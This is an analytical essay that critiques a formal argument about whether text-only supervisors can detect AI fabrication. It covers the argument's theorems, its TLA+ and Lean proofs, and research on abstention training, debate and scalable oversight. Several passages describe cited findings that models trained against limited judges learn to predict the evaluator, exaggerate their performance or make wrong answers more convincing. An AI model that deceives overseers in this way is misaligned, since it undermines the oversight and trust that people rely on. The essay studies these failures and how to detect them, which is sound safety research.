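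Definitions based on belief also have problems with fabrication. Friedl and colleagues' definition of an honest answer does not cover abstaining. An agent that considers all 365 birthdays equally likely could name any of them and count as honest, because it considers no other date more likely. Under Şenol and colleagues' description, which fits fabrication better, an honest agent asserts what it has good reason to assert, qualifies what is uncertain and withholds what it does not know. Mason and Anand's first condition could be amended to require an answer only when the model has information that supports one. This would still exclude a model that never answers, but it would accept the model that answers 700 questions and abstains from 300.

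Truth status is 0 when an answer is "unknown", but it depends only on the query and the world, so an answer that is unknown to one model but verifiable by other means still counts as known. We could instead include the model's knowledge in the world state. Then w_A would be a world in which the model has information about the study, and w_B one in which it does not. Mason and Anand describe the two states this way in their informal introduction. But a model's information affects its policy, so we could no longer assume in the proof that the policy is the same in both worlds.

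### A proof without a judge

Mason and Anand's first theorem includes no supervisor, though they present their results as showing that a supervisor who sees only text cannot verify honesty. The proof includes a query, two worlds, a policy and two responses, but nobody who reads the responses or decides whether to trust them. They define text-only observation just before the theorem but never use it in the proof, and their Lean version has no supervisor either.

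The theorem depends on what information the model receives, not on how much of the model an observer can see. Even if the model's parameters, its per-token entropy and every number it calculates were public, its policy would still depend only on the query, so every step of the proof would still hold. The theorem does not apply to a system that can retrieve different documents in the two worlds, even if that system shows its user only text.

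Mason and Anand's second theorem includes a supervisor, and the main obstacle there is the effort of checking claims. Their first theorem can support a conclusion about judges only with a separate argument, which they give in a short discussion of identifiability.

### Telling the worlds apart

In statistics, something is identifiable if enough observations would reveal it. Two hypotheses that predict the same observations with the same probabilities are not identifiable. Mason and Anand apply this idea to the two worlds. If the policy is the same in w_A and w_B, both worlds produce the same responses with the same probabilities, so no amount of output can show which world is real.

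The argument is correct, and it proves more than that a judge must sometimes fail. A reader who starts with even odds that the Yamamoto study exists will still have even odds after asking the model about it 1,000 times. The answers may show that the model is guessing, but not whether the study exists. To find that out, the reader has to consult something that differs between the two worlds, such as a library catalogue.

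The result again depends on the policy being the same in both worlds. Suppose a model trained in w_A would state a particular conclusion 80% of the time, while one trained in w_B would invent it only 4% of the time. If the odds that the study exists were even beforehand, reading that conclusion once would raise them to 20 to 1. People can learn facts from language models because the facts influence the training data, which influence the responses.

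A judge who cannot tell the two worlds apart may be unable to tell whether an answer is true, but can still tell whether the model made it up. If the training data and the query are the same in both worlds, the model has the same information in both, so a particular answer is a fabrication in both or in neither. If the data contain nothing about the study, a judge who labels any stated conclusion a fabrication is right in both worlds, although the conclusion may be a lucky guess in w_A and is false in w_B. If the data contain several pages describing the study, the model did not invent the conclusion in either world, although it is knowledge in w_A and a learned falsehood in w_B.

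Seeing the model's internal calculations would not help distinguish these worlds, because the same parameters and query produce the same calculations, including the same per-token entropy. To show that text conceals fabrication, an argument would need two situations in which the model has different information but produces the same text.

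## The argument from limited checking, and from adding judges

Unlike their first theorem, Mason and Anand's second theorem includes a supervisor and covers models that can read documents. According to the theorem, if checking a claim takes more resources than the supervisor has, no training process that relies on the supervisor's rewards can make the model honest.

### A supervisor with a budget

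The model now follows a grounded policy, π(r | q, d), where d is the set of documents it receives with the query. The supervisor sees only the text of the response and can use at most B units of time, money or computation to check it.

Let C be the cost of finding out whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists and what it concluded. If C is at most B, the supervisor can finish the check and reward or penalize the answer accordingly. Mason and Anand's theorem concerns the case where C is greater than B. They assume that the supervisor then observes exactly the same thing whether the response is true or invented. The argument has seven steps:

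1. The Yamamoto question has an answer in w_A and none in w_B.
2. The model can state the same plausible conclusion in both worlds. It is correct in w_A and fabricated in w_B.
3. Checking it costs more than B, so the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds.
4. The supervisor therefore gives it the same reward in both.
5. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters according to the reward, so it makes the same adjustment in both.
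6. If training starts from the same parameters, it also ends with the same parameters.
7. Honesty requires the model to state the conclusion in w_A and abstain in w_B, so training cannot produce honesty.

Their Lean proof covers only the step from equal observations to equal adjustments, and they argue for the rest informally.

The third step needs a stronger assumption than limited checking, because an unfinished check can still be informative. Suppose the supervisor can search only half of the places where the study might be. If the study exists, the search has a one in two chance of finding it. A supervisor who started with even odds and found nothing should therefore lower the chance that the study exists from one in two to one in three.

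### Equal parameters, different documents

The main error is in the seventh step. A grounded policy can behave differently in the two worlds even with the same parameters, because it can receive different documents. As with retrieval in the two-worlds argument, it can answer when a search finds the paper and abstain when the search finds nothing.

The fifth step also has a gap. In a common family of training methods, the adjustment after each response is proportional to

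R · ∇ log π(r | q, d)

where R is the reward and the second factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the response more likely. This direction depends on the documents, so equal rewards for the same words can still produce different adjustments.

These gaps show that honest parameters can exist, but not that training will produce them. If the supervisor can never check anything about the Yamamoto study, the rewards for that question won't train the model to make its answer depend on the documents. The model would have to learn to do that from other questions.

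Suppose some training questions are easy to check, and the supervisor gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With a relevant document, the model is right 95% of the time, so answering earns 0.9 points on average. Without one, it is right 5% of the time, so answering loses 0.9 points on average. Training on these questions favours the simple rule of answering when a document supports the answer and abstaining otherwise. If the model applies the same rule to questions that are hard to check, it will be honest about claims that nobody checked, but it may not be honest about them if it learns to treat those questions differently.

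### From checked claims to unchecked ones

Friedl and colleagues prove a more careful result about this kind of generalization. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and every label in training is right. Other code contains errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The model could learn to report whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, but they give different answers on code with the subtle errors.

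The theorem shows that a training method cannot guarantee honesty if it does not favor any one of the models that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce the honest model or the one that predicts the engineer.

Friedl and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern. In those cases, every model that performs optimally will predict the evaluator instead of being honest. A supervisor who gives full reward to any plausible claim that would take too much work to check seems likely to make such mistakes, because a model can learn which claims go unchecked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that training against a judge with no reference answer can make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Mason and Anand's pessimism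 is justified for supervisors who fully reward plausible claims without checking them.

Experiments show that abstention can carry over to questions outside training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions with reference answers, and used another language model to mark the responses. It then tested the trained model on new questions from the same set and on three sets not used in training: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice).

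| Test | Correct, before → after | Abstained, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7% → 42.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% | 55.3% → 16.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% → 67.9% | 1.3% → 23.5% | 27.1% → 8.6% |
| BioASQ | 55.8% → 57.7% | 0.3% → 32.8% | 43.9% → 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% → 80.0% | 0.3% → 9.1% | 18.0% → 10.9% |

On BioASQ, the share of the model's answers that were wrong fell from 44% before training to 14% afterwards, although none of the rewards came from a biomedical test set. This is good evidence that a model can learn more than a list of questions to avoid. It is weaker evidence about claims that nobody can check, because all four tests consist of short questions with known answers. A model could behave differently when it detects that a claim is too obscure for anyone to verify.

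In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found a comparable effect for lying, which they define as generating statements the model believes to be false. Fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data was among the best techniques across varied test settings. A model can fabricate without lying or holding a false belief, so this result applies to fabrication only indirectly.

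### Rewarding "I don't know"

A supervisor can discourage fabrication without telling the two worlds apart. Suppose the supervisor keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and also gives −0.2 for any claim that would take too much work to check. The Yamamoto conclusion still gets the same reward in both worlds, as the theorem requires. But abstention now scores higher, so training pushes the model to abstain in both. Abstaining is honest in w_B but violates Mason and Anand's definition of honesty in w_A, so their conclusion technically still holds, even though the model has stopped fabricating.

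A model that follows these rewards perfectly will withhold some answers it could have given. For example, if 400 out of 1,000 questions take too many resources to check, and the model has enough information to answer half of those 400, it will withhold 200 answers.

Even when every answer can be checked, the reward for abstaining is difficult to set. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when 2p − 1 is greater than a, or

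p > (1 + a)/2

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of a on medical exam questions with four options. At a = −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which a blind guess reaches, and neither model abstained. At a = 0.3, the threshold is 65%. Qwen-3-4B then gave 48.0% correct and 10.3% wrong answers and abstained on 41.0% of questions, while the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on all of them, which is a clear failure even though the test sets had only about 100 questions. Small differences between settings mean little with so few questions.

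Gao and colleagues explain how this can happen. The training method they studied draws several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, so the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. If the model starts abstaining on everything, all the responses in a group get the same score and learning stops. They call this the "abstention trap". To prevent it, they train in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else on half of the questions, so a group with only wrong answers and abstentions no longer reinforces abstaining. On the other half, and on every question in the second stage, the model earns a reward for abstaining only when none of its sampled responses is correct.

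The trap is avoidable. *TruthRL* (2025), which uses fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, points out that abstention scores lower than a correct answer in any group that contains both. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with these rewards, it abstained on 53.6% of NaturalQuestions but still answered 34.9% of them correctly.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for an error. A model could earn a perfect score by never answering, but Qwen3-8B did not do this. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and its abstentions were not random. The paper's explanation is that the smallest change that raised the model's reward was to keep the answers it was confident about and express uncertainty elsewhere. The same rewards can therefore allow very different behaviour, so a proof about rewards alone cannot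 determine which behaviour training will produce.

### Training or deployment

Mason and Anand are concerned with verification at deployment, when a trained model is answering users. They exclude retraining a model to be honest, because training allows unlimited time per example and uses datasets prepared with full information about the facts.

This does not fit a theorem about learning. A deployed model's parameters are usually fixed, so there is no training process whose failure the theorem could explain. If developers can check every training example, C is never greater than B during training, and the third step fails. Yet Mason and Anand also say the result covers RLHF and instruction tuning, which are training methods.

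The theorem makes most sense when the training rewards come from someone with little time, such as a paid rater with a few minutes per response or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. For a model that has stopped learning, the argument reduces to the claim that a supervisor who observes the same thing in two situations will give the same verdict, which is true but can be shown without discussing rewards or parameters.

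The argument also depends on how the budget is defined. In the theorem, B limits the effort for each query, so a supervisor cannot save effort on easy claims and use it on a hard one. Mason and Anand instead define the budget in their experiment as the share of responses that get a full check. Suppose a supervisor fully checks a random 10% of claims like the Yamamoto conclusion, giving those a reward of 1 or −1 and the rest 0. The average reward for stating the conclusion is then 0.1 in w_A and −0.1 in w_B. The rewards differ at any checking rate above zero, although a lower rate makes learning slower.

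Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF with human raters who see only part of what happens. They prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model will exaggerate its performance, go to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both. They also ask how much developers could learn about the raters' goal from the feedback if they knew exactly what the raters could not see and accounted for it. In some cases the feedback determines the goal, apart from a constant that does not affect which behaviour is best, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity always remains. Limited observation alone therefore does not settle whether training can succeed.

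### Judges who judge other judges

If one judge is not good enough, it is natural to add another. Mason and Anand's lemma on stacked judges is meant to show that this gains nothing. In their stack, the first judge reads the response and gives a verdict, the second judge reads only that verdict and gives another, and so on. If Obs_i is what judge i sees, then

Obs_{i+1} = f_i(Obs_i)

for some fixed function f_i. Two responses that look the same to the first judge therefore look the same to every later judge. A corollary extends this by induction to any number of judges.

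The principle behind the lemma is the data-processing inequality. Information theorists measure how much an observation Y reveals about an unknown X by the mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about X, in bits. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose half of a model's responses are knowledge and half are fabrications, so a judge starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. The wording is plain in 80% of known answers and 40% of fabrications, and hedged in the rest. The wording provides about 0.125 bits of information, and the best possible judge is right 70% of the time. If a first judge tells a second whether the wording was plain but is wrong one time in ten, the report provides only about 0.077 bits, and the second judge can be right at most 66% of the time. The inequality also covers judges who make random choices and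 so are not fixed functions.

The lemma limits the information that reaches a judge, but not how well the judge uses it. A second judge can't do better than the best possible reader of the text, but the first judge may do much worse than that reader. If the first judge is careless and passes on the whole text with a few notes, a careful second judge can easily do better.

The lemma also does not limit how much judges can check. In the corollary, Mason and Anand write that each new judge inherits the budget B. But if a response has 20 citations and each judge can check five, four judges who divide the work can check them all. The lemma does not cover this arrangement, because each judge has to see part of the original response and consult something outside it.

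Several other ways of using more than one judge also fall outside the lemma, including choosing a judge with relevant knowledge. A biologist who would know of any real Yamamoto study can reach different verdicts on the same text in w_A and w_B, so f_i is no longer the same function in both worlds. The same is true of a second language model trained on different data. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model's disagreement with an answer can reveal an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family worked as well as a substantially stronger one. On TriviaQA, stronger models were better checkers. The tests measured whether answers were correct, which is not quite the same as whether the first model had support for them.

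Mason and Anand also exclude judges who ask the model further questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a user accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 30% for each check, a false claim passes five of them at most 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. The 30% limit must hold whatever the earlier replies were. Otherwise, a model could make the later checks worthless by steering the user towards questions it can answer smoothly.

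In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of debate to the information the opponents bring out, which a judge would not get from the answer alone. Opponents can also invent problems, so the judge has to assess their objections too.

The last exclusion applies to judges who reread the original response. Mason and Anand accept that a first judge can help by selecting responses for a second judge to examine, as in their own experiment. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 responses are fabrications and that an expert has time to check 100. A random selection would contain about 20 fabrications. If a first judge can select 100 responses of which 60% are fabrications, the expert will find 60. The gain comes from directing the expert's time to responses that are more likely to be fabrications. Rereading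 alone still cannot separate a known answer from a fabricated one with identical text.

### How fast the cost of checking grows

Mason and Anand give a separate argument that checking long responses will exceed a supervisor's budget. They represent a response as a graph whose points, V, are the individual claims, names and intermediate conclusions. Its links, E, are the dependencies between them, such as the requirement that Marta Oldenkamp graduated after she was born. A supervisor who checks consistency has to examine every link, so the work is at least proportional to |E|. They say that |E| grows faster than |V| because each claim is part of several dependencies, and call the work "superlinear".

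The proof does not support the word "superlinear". If each claim has at most k links, there are at most k|V|/2 links altogether, because every link joins two claims. The number of links therefore grows at most linearly. With k = 4, a response with 100 claims has at most 200 links, and one with 1,000 claims has at most 2,000. For growth to be superlinear, the average number of links per claim has to rise with the length of the response. This would happen if every claim depended on every other, and 1,000 claims would then have 499,500 links. Mason and Anand do not show that ordinary writing is like this.

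A supervisor may not have to check every link, even when there are that many. If a biography lists 1,000 dated events in order, there are 499,500 pairs of events to keep consistent, but the supervisor only has to compare each event with the next, which takes 999 comparisons. If each event comes before the next, it also comes before all the later ones.

Checking a computation can sometimes take much less work than repeating it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) draws on proof systems that let a weaker program check the output of a hard computation done by a powerful but untrusted one. Such systems might be used to verify a model's answer about a large dataset while looking up only a few items in it. Some of these methods require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output would stay the same if a small fraction of the items changed. A claim that rests on one paper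 by Dr. Yamamoto is not robust in this sense.

The second theorem requires only that C is greater than B, so it does not need superlinear growth. If each claim takes two minutes to check and the supervisor has ten minutes, any response with more than five claims is too long to check in full. An invented biography can be perfectly consistent, so someone has to compare its claims with outside records to expose it.

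The kind of claim often matters more than the length. Finding the factors in the equation 8051 = 83 × 97 takes some work, but anyone can check them by multiplying. 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8,051. The equation is true in every world, so no pair of worlds can make it true in one and false in the other. It is also good evidence that the model calculated or remembered the factors, because only one of the 4,095 pairs of two-digit numbers gives 8051.

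Multiplying by the method taught in schools takes a superlinear amount of work, since doubling the number of digits in both factors roughly quadruples it. But two 100-digit numbers require only about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, so the work can grow faster than length and still be far below B.

A citation to Dr. Yamamoto's study is about as short as the equation, but its text doesn't show whether the study exists. If an online index covers the journal, a supervisor can look the study up in seconds and then read it to see whether it supports the claim. If the journal exists only in print, the supervisor may have to go to a library. If the citation is too vague to identify a journal, the supervisor may never be able to rule out that the study exists.

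Mason and Anand also conclude that users and auditors who see only text cannot verify a model's honesty, so the system's owner, who can see the model's internal state, is solely responsible for it. This conclusion is too broad, because outsiders can check some claims themselves. Any user can multiply 83 by 97 or search a journal index without the owner's help, and the owner could not tell from the model's internal state whether a printed journal contains Dr. Yamamoto's paper.

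## How the argument is written in TLA+

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Tony Mason also states the argument in TLA+ and Lean, two languages that programs can check. His TLA+ specifications describe two systems. In the first, the judge sees only text and accepts a lie. In the second, the judge also sees labels that describe where the text came from, and it does not accept the lie. Both results follow almost directly from how Mason defines the judges and the labels, so they add little support to the claim that text cannot reveal fabrication.

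### States, steps and invariants

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented TLA+ in the 1990s, and Lamport's *Specifying Systems* (2002) is a book-length guide to the language and its tools. Engineers use it to look for design faults that ordinary tests miss because they appear only when events happen in an unusual order. Amazon Web Services has used it since 2011 on products such as its S3 storage service, according to Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*

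A TLA+ specification is a logical formula that defines a state machine, as *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era* explains. Each state assigns a value to every variable. Lamport's web page *A High-Level View of TLA+* describes the two parts of the definition as an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps, or pairs of successive states.

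Suppose a supervisor can check up to three claims in each response, and the variable `used` counts the checks so far:

```
Init == used = 0
Next == used' = IF used < 3 THEN used + 1 ELSE 0
WithinBudget == used <= 3
```

The double equals sign means "is defined as". The first line sets the count to zero at the start. In the second line, a step adds one to the count, or returns it to zero when the supervisor has made three checks and moves on to another response. The prime after `used` marks its value after the step, while a variable without a prime has its value from before the step (Lamport, *Chapter in Software Specification Methods*, 2006). The third line is an invariant, a property that should be true in every state the system can reach.

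The first two lines combine into one formula:

Init ∧ □[Next]_used

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the box means "always". The formula is true of a sequence of states if the sequence starts with a count of zero and every step either follows `Next` or leaves `used` unchanged. *TLA in Pictures* gives this as the standard form. An author can add fairness conditions, which require certain steps to happen eventually.

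The program TLC checks specifications like this one. It begins with the starting states, finds every state that a step can lead to, and repeats this until there are no new states, testing the invariant in each one. Here it finds four states, with counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the invariant is true in all of them. If the author had mistakenly written `used <= 3` in the second line, the count could reach 4, and TLC would print the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. TLC can catch this mistake because the author stated the limit in the invariant, separately from the rule for taking steps.

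TLC needs a finite version of the system, so its result for a limit of three checks does not automatically cover other limits. Bisharat and colleagues note that TLA+ has a separate proof tool for systems with infinitely many states.

### A judge that accepts plausible lies

Mason's first specification, `EpistemicImpossibility`, starts with three sets of texts. `GroundTruths` contains responses grounded in reality, `PlausibleLies` contains false but believable responses, and `ObviousLies` contains false responses that are easy to detect. A small version could have one statement about Marta Oldenkamp in each set: "She studied in Leiden", "Her thesis was about tides" and "She was born on the Moon".

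The specification has three variables: `internal_state` is the set of responses the system could give, `interface_out` is what the observer sees, and `vector_clock` is the system's record of what caused each response. The name `vector_clock` comes from distributed computing, where a vector clock records which events could have influenced which others.

A step with the name `Linearize` produces the output. It can happen whenever `internal_state` contains at least one response. It picks one of them and copies its text to the output:

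```
interface_out' = chosen
```

The other two variables stay the same. If the Leiden and tides statements are both available, this step can lead to either of two states, one for each statement. To represent text-only observation, the observer in both states sees a sentence and nothing from `vector_clock`.

The judge takes one line:

```
JudgeVerify(text) == text \notin ObviousLies
```

The operator `\notin` means "is not a member of". The judge therefore rejects the Moon statement and accepts the other two. To state that this judge makes a mistake, Mason defines a condition with the name `Indistinguishable`:

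```
\E h \in PlausibleLies:
   /\ JudgeVerify(h) = TRUE
   /\ IsHonest(h, vector_clock) = FALSE
```

The symbol `\E` means "there exists", and `/\` means "and". The condition is true if the judge accepts at least one plausible lie that the system's own record marks as dishonest.

With three statements, this is easy to work out by hand, without searching the system's states. The tides statement is not in `ObviousLies`, so the judge accepts it. It is a lie, so `IsHonest` should be false, which makes the condition true.

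The condition applies the judge directly to the set of plausible lies and never uses `interface_out`, which is what the observer sees. If `Linearize` exported all of `vector_clock` along with the text, the condition would still be true, because `JudgeVerify` would not use the extra information.

The name `Indistinguishable` is also misleading, because the condition concerns a single lie and includes no true response to compare with it. In the small version, the true statement and the plausible lie have different words, so a different judge could separate them from text alone:

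```
JudgeVerify(text) == text \in GroundTruths
```

This judge accepts the Leiden statement and rejects the other two. It makes no mistakes as long as `GroundTruths` shares no texts with the other sets. No real judge has a complete list of true responses, but the published judge already has a complete list of obvious lies. The two judges receive the same text and differ only in the information they have about the world.

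The specification is meant to capture the difficulty that the same words can come from either knowledge or fabrication. To do so, it has to compare two runs of the system and cover every possible judge, instead of testing one judge on one lie.

### What TLC found

Mason reports that TLC explored about 2¹² (4,096) reachable states and found a counterexample, and he describes the result as "Indistinguishable property violated". But under the condition as he prints it, a violation would be the opposite of what he wants to show. TLC reports a violation when it reaches a state in which an invariant is false. `Indistinguishable` is true when the judge accepts a lie, so a violation would mean that TLC found a state in which the judge accepts no lie.

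Most likely, he asked TLC to check the negation, that the judge never accepts a plausible lie. TLC would then report the tides statement as a counterexample, which would match his description. Alternatively, `IsHonest` may depend on entries in `vector_clock` that are missing at the start. The printed condition would then be false in the first state for a reason unrelated to the judge.

The paper's appendix omits the initial condition, the next-state relation and the definition of `IsHonest`, so it does not show which explanation is right. The complete specification, in the paper's repository `fsgeek/ai-honesty` at commit a9c1334, should resolve the question. The substance of the claim does not depend on the answer, because a judge who accepts everything outside `ObviousLies` will accept any plausible lie that is not in that set.

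The number of states adds little for the same reason. In the budget example, TLC had to follow the steps to find out whether the count could reach 4. But in this specification, `Linearize` leaves `vector_clock` unchanged, so producing an output can't change whether the condition holds.

### Labels that are correct by definition

The second specification, `epistemic_tensor`, adds a variable with the name `topology_map` and exports three things in place of one. The observer now receives the text, its provenance and a label for its coherence. Mason calls this combination a tensor. The provenance comes from `vector_clock` and the coherence label from `topology_map`. The new judge accepts a response if it passes three tests:

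```
/\ text \notin ObviousLies
/\ topo = "Coherent"
/\ prov = "TrainingData"
```

The first test is the old judge's only test. The other two require the response to have a coherent internal pattern and to come from the training data. The Leiden statement passes if its labels are "Coherent" and "TrainingData". The tides statement fails if either of its labels differs from these.

TLC again explored about 4,096 states, and Mason reports that an invariant named `Verifiability` held in all of them. He says this shows that no plausible lie passes both the provenance and coherence tests, but whether a lie passes depends on its labels, which he chose. He acknowledges that two assumptions are "encoded by construction": fabrications have a provenance that sets them apart, and text-only judges cannot access provenance.

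Changing these choices can reverse both results without changing what either interface exports:

| Version | What the judge receives | Does a plausible lie pass? |
|---|---|---|
| First specification, as published | Text | Yes |
| First specification, with a judge who accepts only members of `GroundTruths` | Text | No |
| Second specification, as published | Text and labels | No |
| Second specification, with "Coherent" and "TrainingData" as the labels of one plausible lie | Text and labels | Yes |

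Comparing the published versions therefore shows only that a judge accepts plausible lies if it has no test for them, and does not accept them if it has a perfect test. The comparison does not show that text is insufficient or that internal signals are sufficient.

The statements about Oldenkamp show why the perfect test is hard to justify. The claim that she won the Delft Medal in 1988 is false but believable, so it belongs in `PlausibleLies`. But the model learned it from many pages in its training data, so an accurate provenance label would be "TrainingData", and the judge would accept the claim if it was also coherent. The specification avoids this case by treating all plausible falsehoods as fabrications and assuming that every fabrication has distinctive provenance.

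The judge can also make the opposite error and reject a true answer. If a model retrieves a document containing Oldenkamp's birthday while answering, and the system cites it, the answer is true and supported. The judge still rejects it because its provenance is not "TrainingData". An invariant that only forbids accepting plausible lies would not expose this error, since even a judge who rejects every response would satisfy that invariant. A useful test also has to require the judge to accept known answers.

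*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes a similar weakness in specifications that beginners write with the help of language models. In one example, a step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block", and the property to check is that `decision` is "block" if `gadgetDetected` is true. Because the step sets both values, the property can fail only if the author wrote the step incorrectly. In another example, the specification permits an import if either of two conditions holds, and the property is that it permits no import when neither holds. The article calls such properties "tautologically true".

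Still, according to the article, obvious properties are useful for confirming that a system behaves as its author expects. This fairly describes what Mason's specifications achieve. He writes that "These are conditional formal results" and that the specifications demonstrate the internal consistency of their definitions. Elsewhere he writes, less carefully, that the first specification shows that "a bounded text-only supervisor" cannot tell plausible fabrications from the truth. The specification shows this only for one judge, which he defined to accept every lie outside a fixed list.

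The printed parts of the specifications contain no queries, probabilities, training or budget for checking, although Mason introduces the specifications as formal versions of the paper's core theoretical contributions. The first theorem depends on a policy that has to behave differently in two worlds, and the second depends on rewards that are the same in both. Neither argument can be reconstructed from the printed parts, which describe a judge who compares a text with a list.

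### What the Lean proofs take as inputs

Lean proofs are closer to the theorems. A theorem in Lean has a list of inputs and a conclusion, and the program checks that the proof derives the conclusion from the inputs. An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Mason's 208-line file contains no `sorry`, so its conclusions follow from its inputs. He states openly that the assumptions are in the inputs.

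| Result | Main inputs | What Lean derives | Informal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worlds | One policy for both worlds | The policy cannot be honest in both | Real models have policies of this kind |
| Learning | Equal observations, and updates that depend only on observations | Equal updates | Training cannot produce honesty |
| Stacked judges | Equal observations for the first judge | Equal verdicts from every later judge | Known and fabricated answers can look identical to the first judge |

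Lean checks the two-worlds theorem in full. The inputs include a policy, the two honesty requirements, and the condition that the probabilities of the correct response and abstention add up to at most 1. A standard Lean procedure for linear inequalities derives the contradiction.

That last input replaces a step of the written proof. The two probabilities are limited to a total of 1 only because the correct response and abstention are different. If they were the same response, a policy could give it with probability 1 and satisfy both requirements. Mason could have derived the limit in Lean from the definition of a probability distribution, but he can safely assume it because he treats the two responses as different.

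The important assumption is in the definition of a policy, which takes a query and a response as inputs but not the world. If the theorem had a separate policy for the model trained in each world, there would be no contradiction. Lean therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it cannot confirm that the policy stays the same when the training data differ.

Lean checks much less of the learning theorem, which concludes that the training procedure makes the same update to the parameters in both worlds. The two-line proof combines two properties. The observations are equal in both worlds (`indistinguishable`, a property of the supervisor), and equal observations lead to equal updates (`update_depends_on_obs`, a property of the learning algorithm).

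The theorem is called `learnability_impossibility`, but its conclusion covers only a single update, not honesty or where training ends up. Mason argues informally from that conclusion to a failure to learn honesty, and in that step overlooks that a model can receive different documents in the two worlds.

The Lean version also assumes more about the supervisor than the written theorem does. In the written theorem, the supervisor cannot tell the worlds apart for a particular question because checking the answer would exceed the budget. The printed Lean theorem has no cost or budget. It applies the supervisor's `indistinguishable` property directly to any ambiguous question, so the property must hold for all of them. A supervisor who could check the fabricated response to even one such question, perhaps by looking in a library catalogue, would not count as a `BoundedSupervisor`.

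The results on stacked judges are complete but simple. Mason covers any number of judges by induction, extending the proof one judge at a time. The induction isn't strictly necessary, because the theorem assumes that the two observations are equal, and any fixed calculation gives equal results for equal inputs.

The first TLA+ specification does not satisfy this assumption. The judge receives the text, and the Leiden and tides statements are different texts, so the observations are not equal and the Lean result on stacked judges does not apply to that pair. It would apply to a known birthday and a guessed one that both appear as "14 June".

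### Passing a checker and describing the right system

TLC checks a specification against properties that the specification's author supplies. It has no information about the real system, so it cannot check whether the specification describes that system accurately. Specula is a program that writes TLA+ specifications. In 2026, its team described a case where this limitation of TLC caused a problem, in an account published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers.

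The team had asked the language model Claude for a specification of Etcd, a data store that runs on several machines and keeps their copies of the data consistent with a procedure called Raft. The specification had no syntax errors and ran successfully in TLC. The team then noticed that it resembled the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It described Raft reasonably well but had very little to do with the details of Etcd's code.

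The team built SysMoBench, a benchmark of eleven systems, to find such mismatches. It tests whether a specification has correct syntax, runs in TLC, matches the real code's behaviour, and satisfies important properties. To compare a specification with the code, the team records the code as it runs and divides the recording into steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after. TLC then checks whether the specification allows each action to lead from the state before it to the state after it.

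Leading language models scored close to 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for matching the code and 41% for satisfying the properties. One mismatch was in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of machines. In ZooKeeper's leader elections, each machine stores the latest vote from every other machine. If machine C switches its vote from A to B, the new vote replaces the old one. Sonnet's specification kept both, so it could count two votes from C.

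The same specification also left out behaviour that happens regularly. Each message carries the number of an election round. When a machine in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code moves the machine to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet's specification did not allow a machine to process a message from a later round. TLC examines only the states that a specification can reach, so it would never have checked the states that follow in the real system.

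These errors are avoidable. SIGOPS reports that Specula, which can examine a system's code and revise its own work, achieved full scores on the benchmark's tests of behaviour and properties. Those scores are evidence only about the behaviour that the team recorded. In one run, one way of acquiring a lock never occurred, so the benchmark could not test that part of the specification.

Bisharat and colleagues asked 25 language models with publicly available parameters to write TLA+ specifications from English descriptions, and counted a specification as semantically correct if it passed TLC. With their most successful prompting method, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%) passed. They warn that a specification can have correct syntax and describe the wrong behaviour. As in the Etcd example, a specification can also run without being accurate, so some of the 56 might describe something other than what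 the English text asked for.

Mason's specifications could also be compared with recorded behaviour. For the first one, researchers could record real models' responses and a text-only judge's verdicts on them. The specification requires the judge to accept every plausible lie that is not on the list of obvious ones. But a judge that rejects unusually long responses would catch some plausible lies, since fabrications in Mason's own test tended to be longer. It would also reject some true responses. The specification allows neither kind of rejection, even though this judge sees only text.

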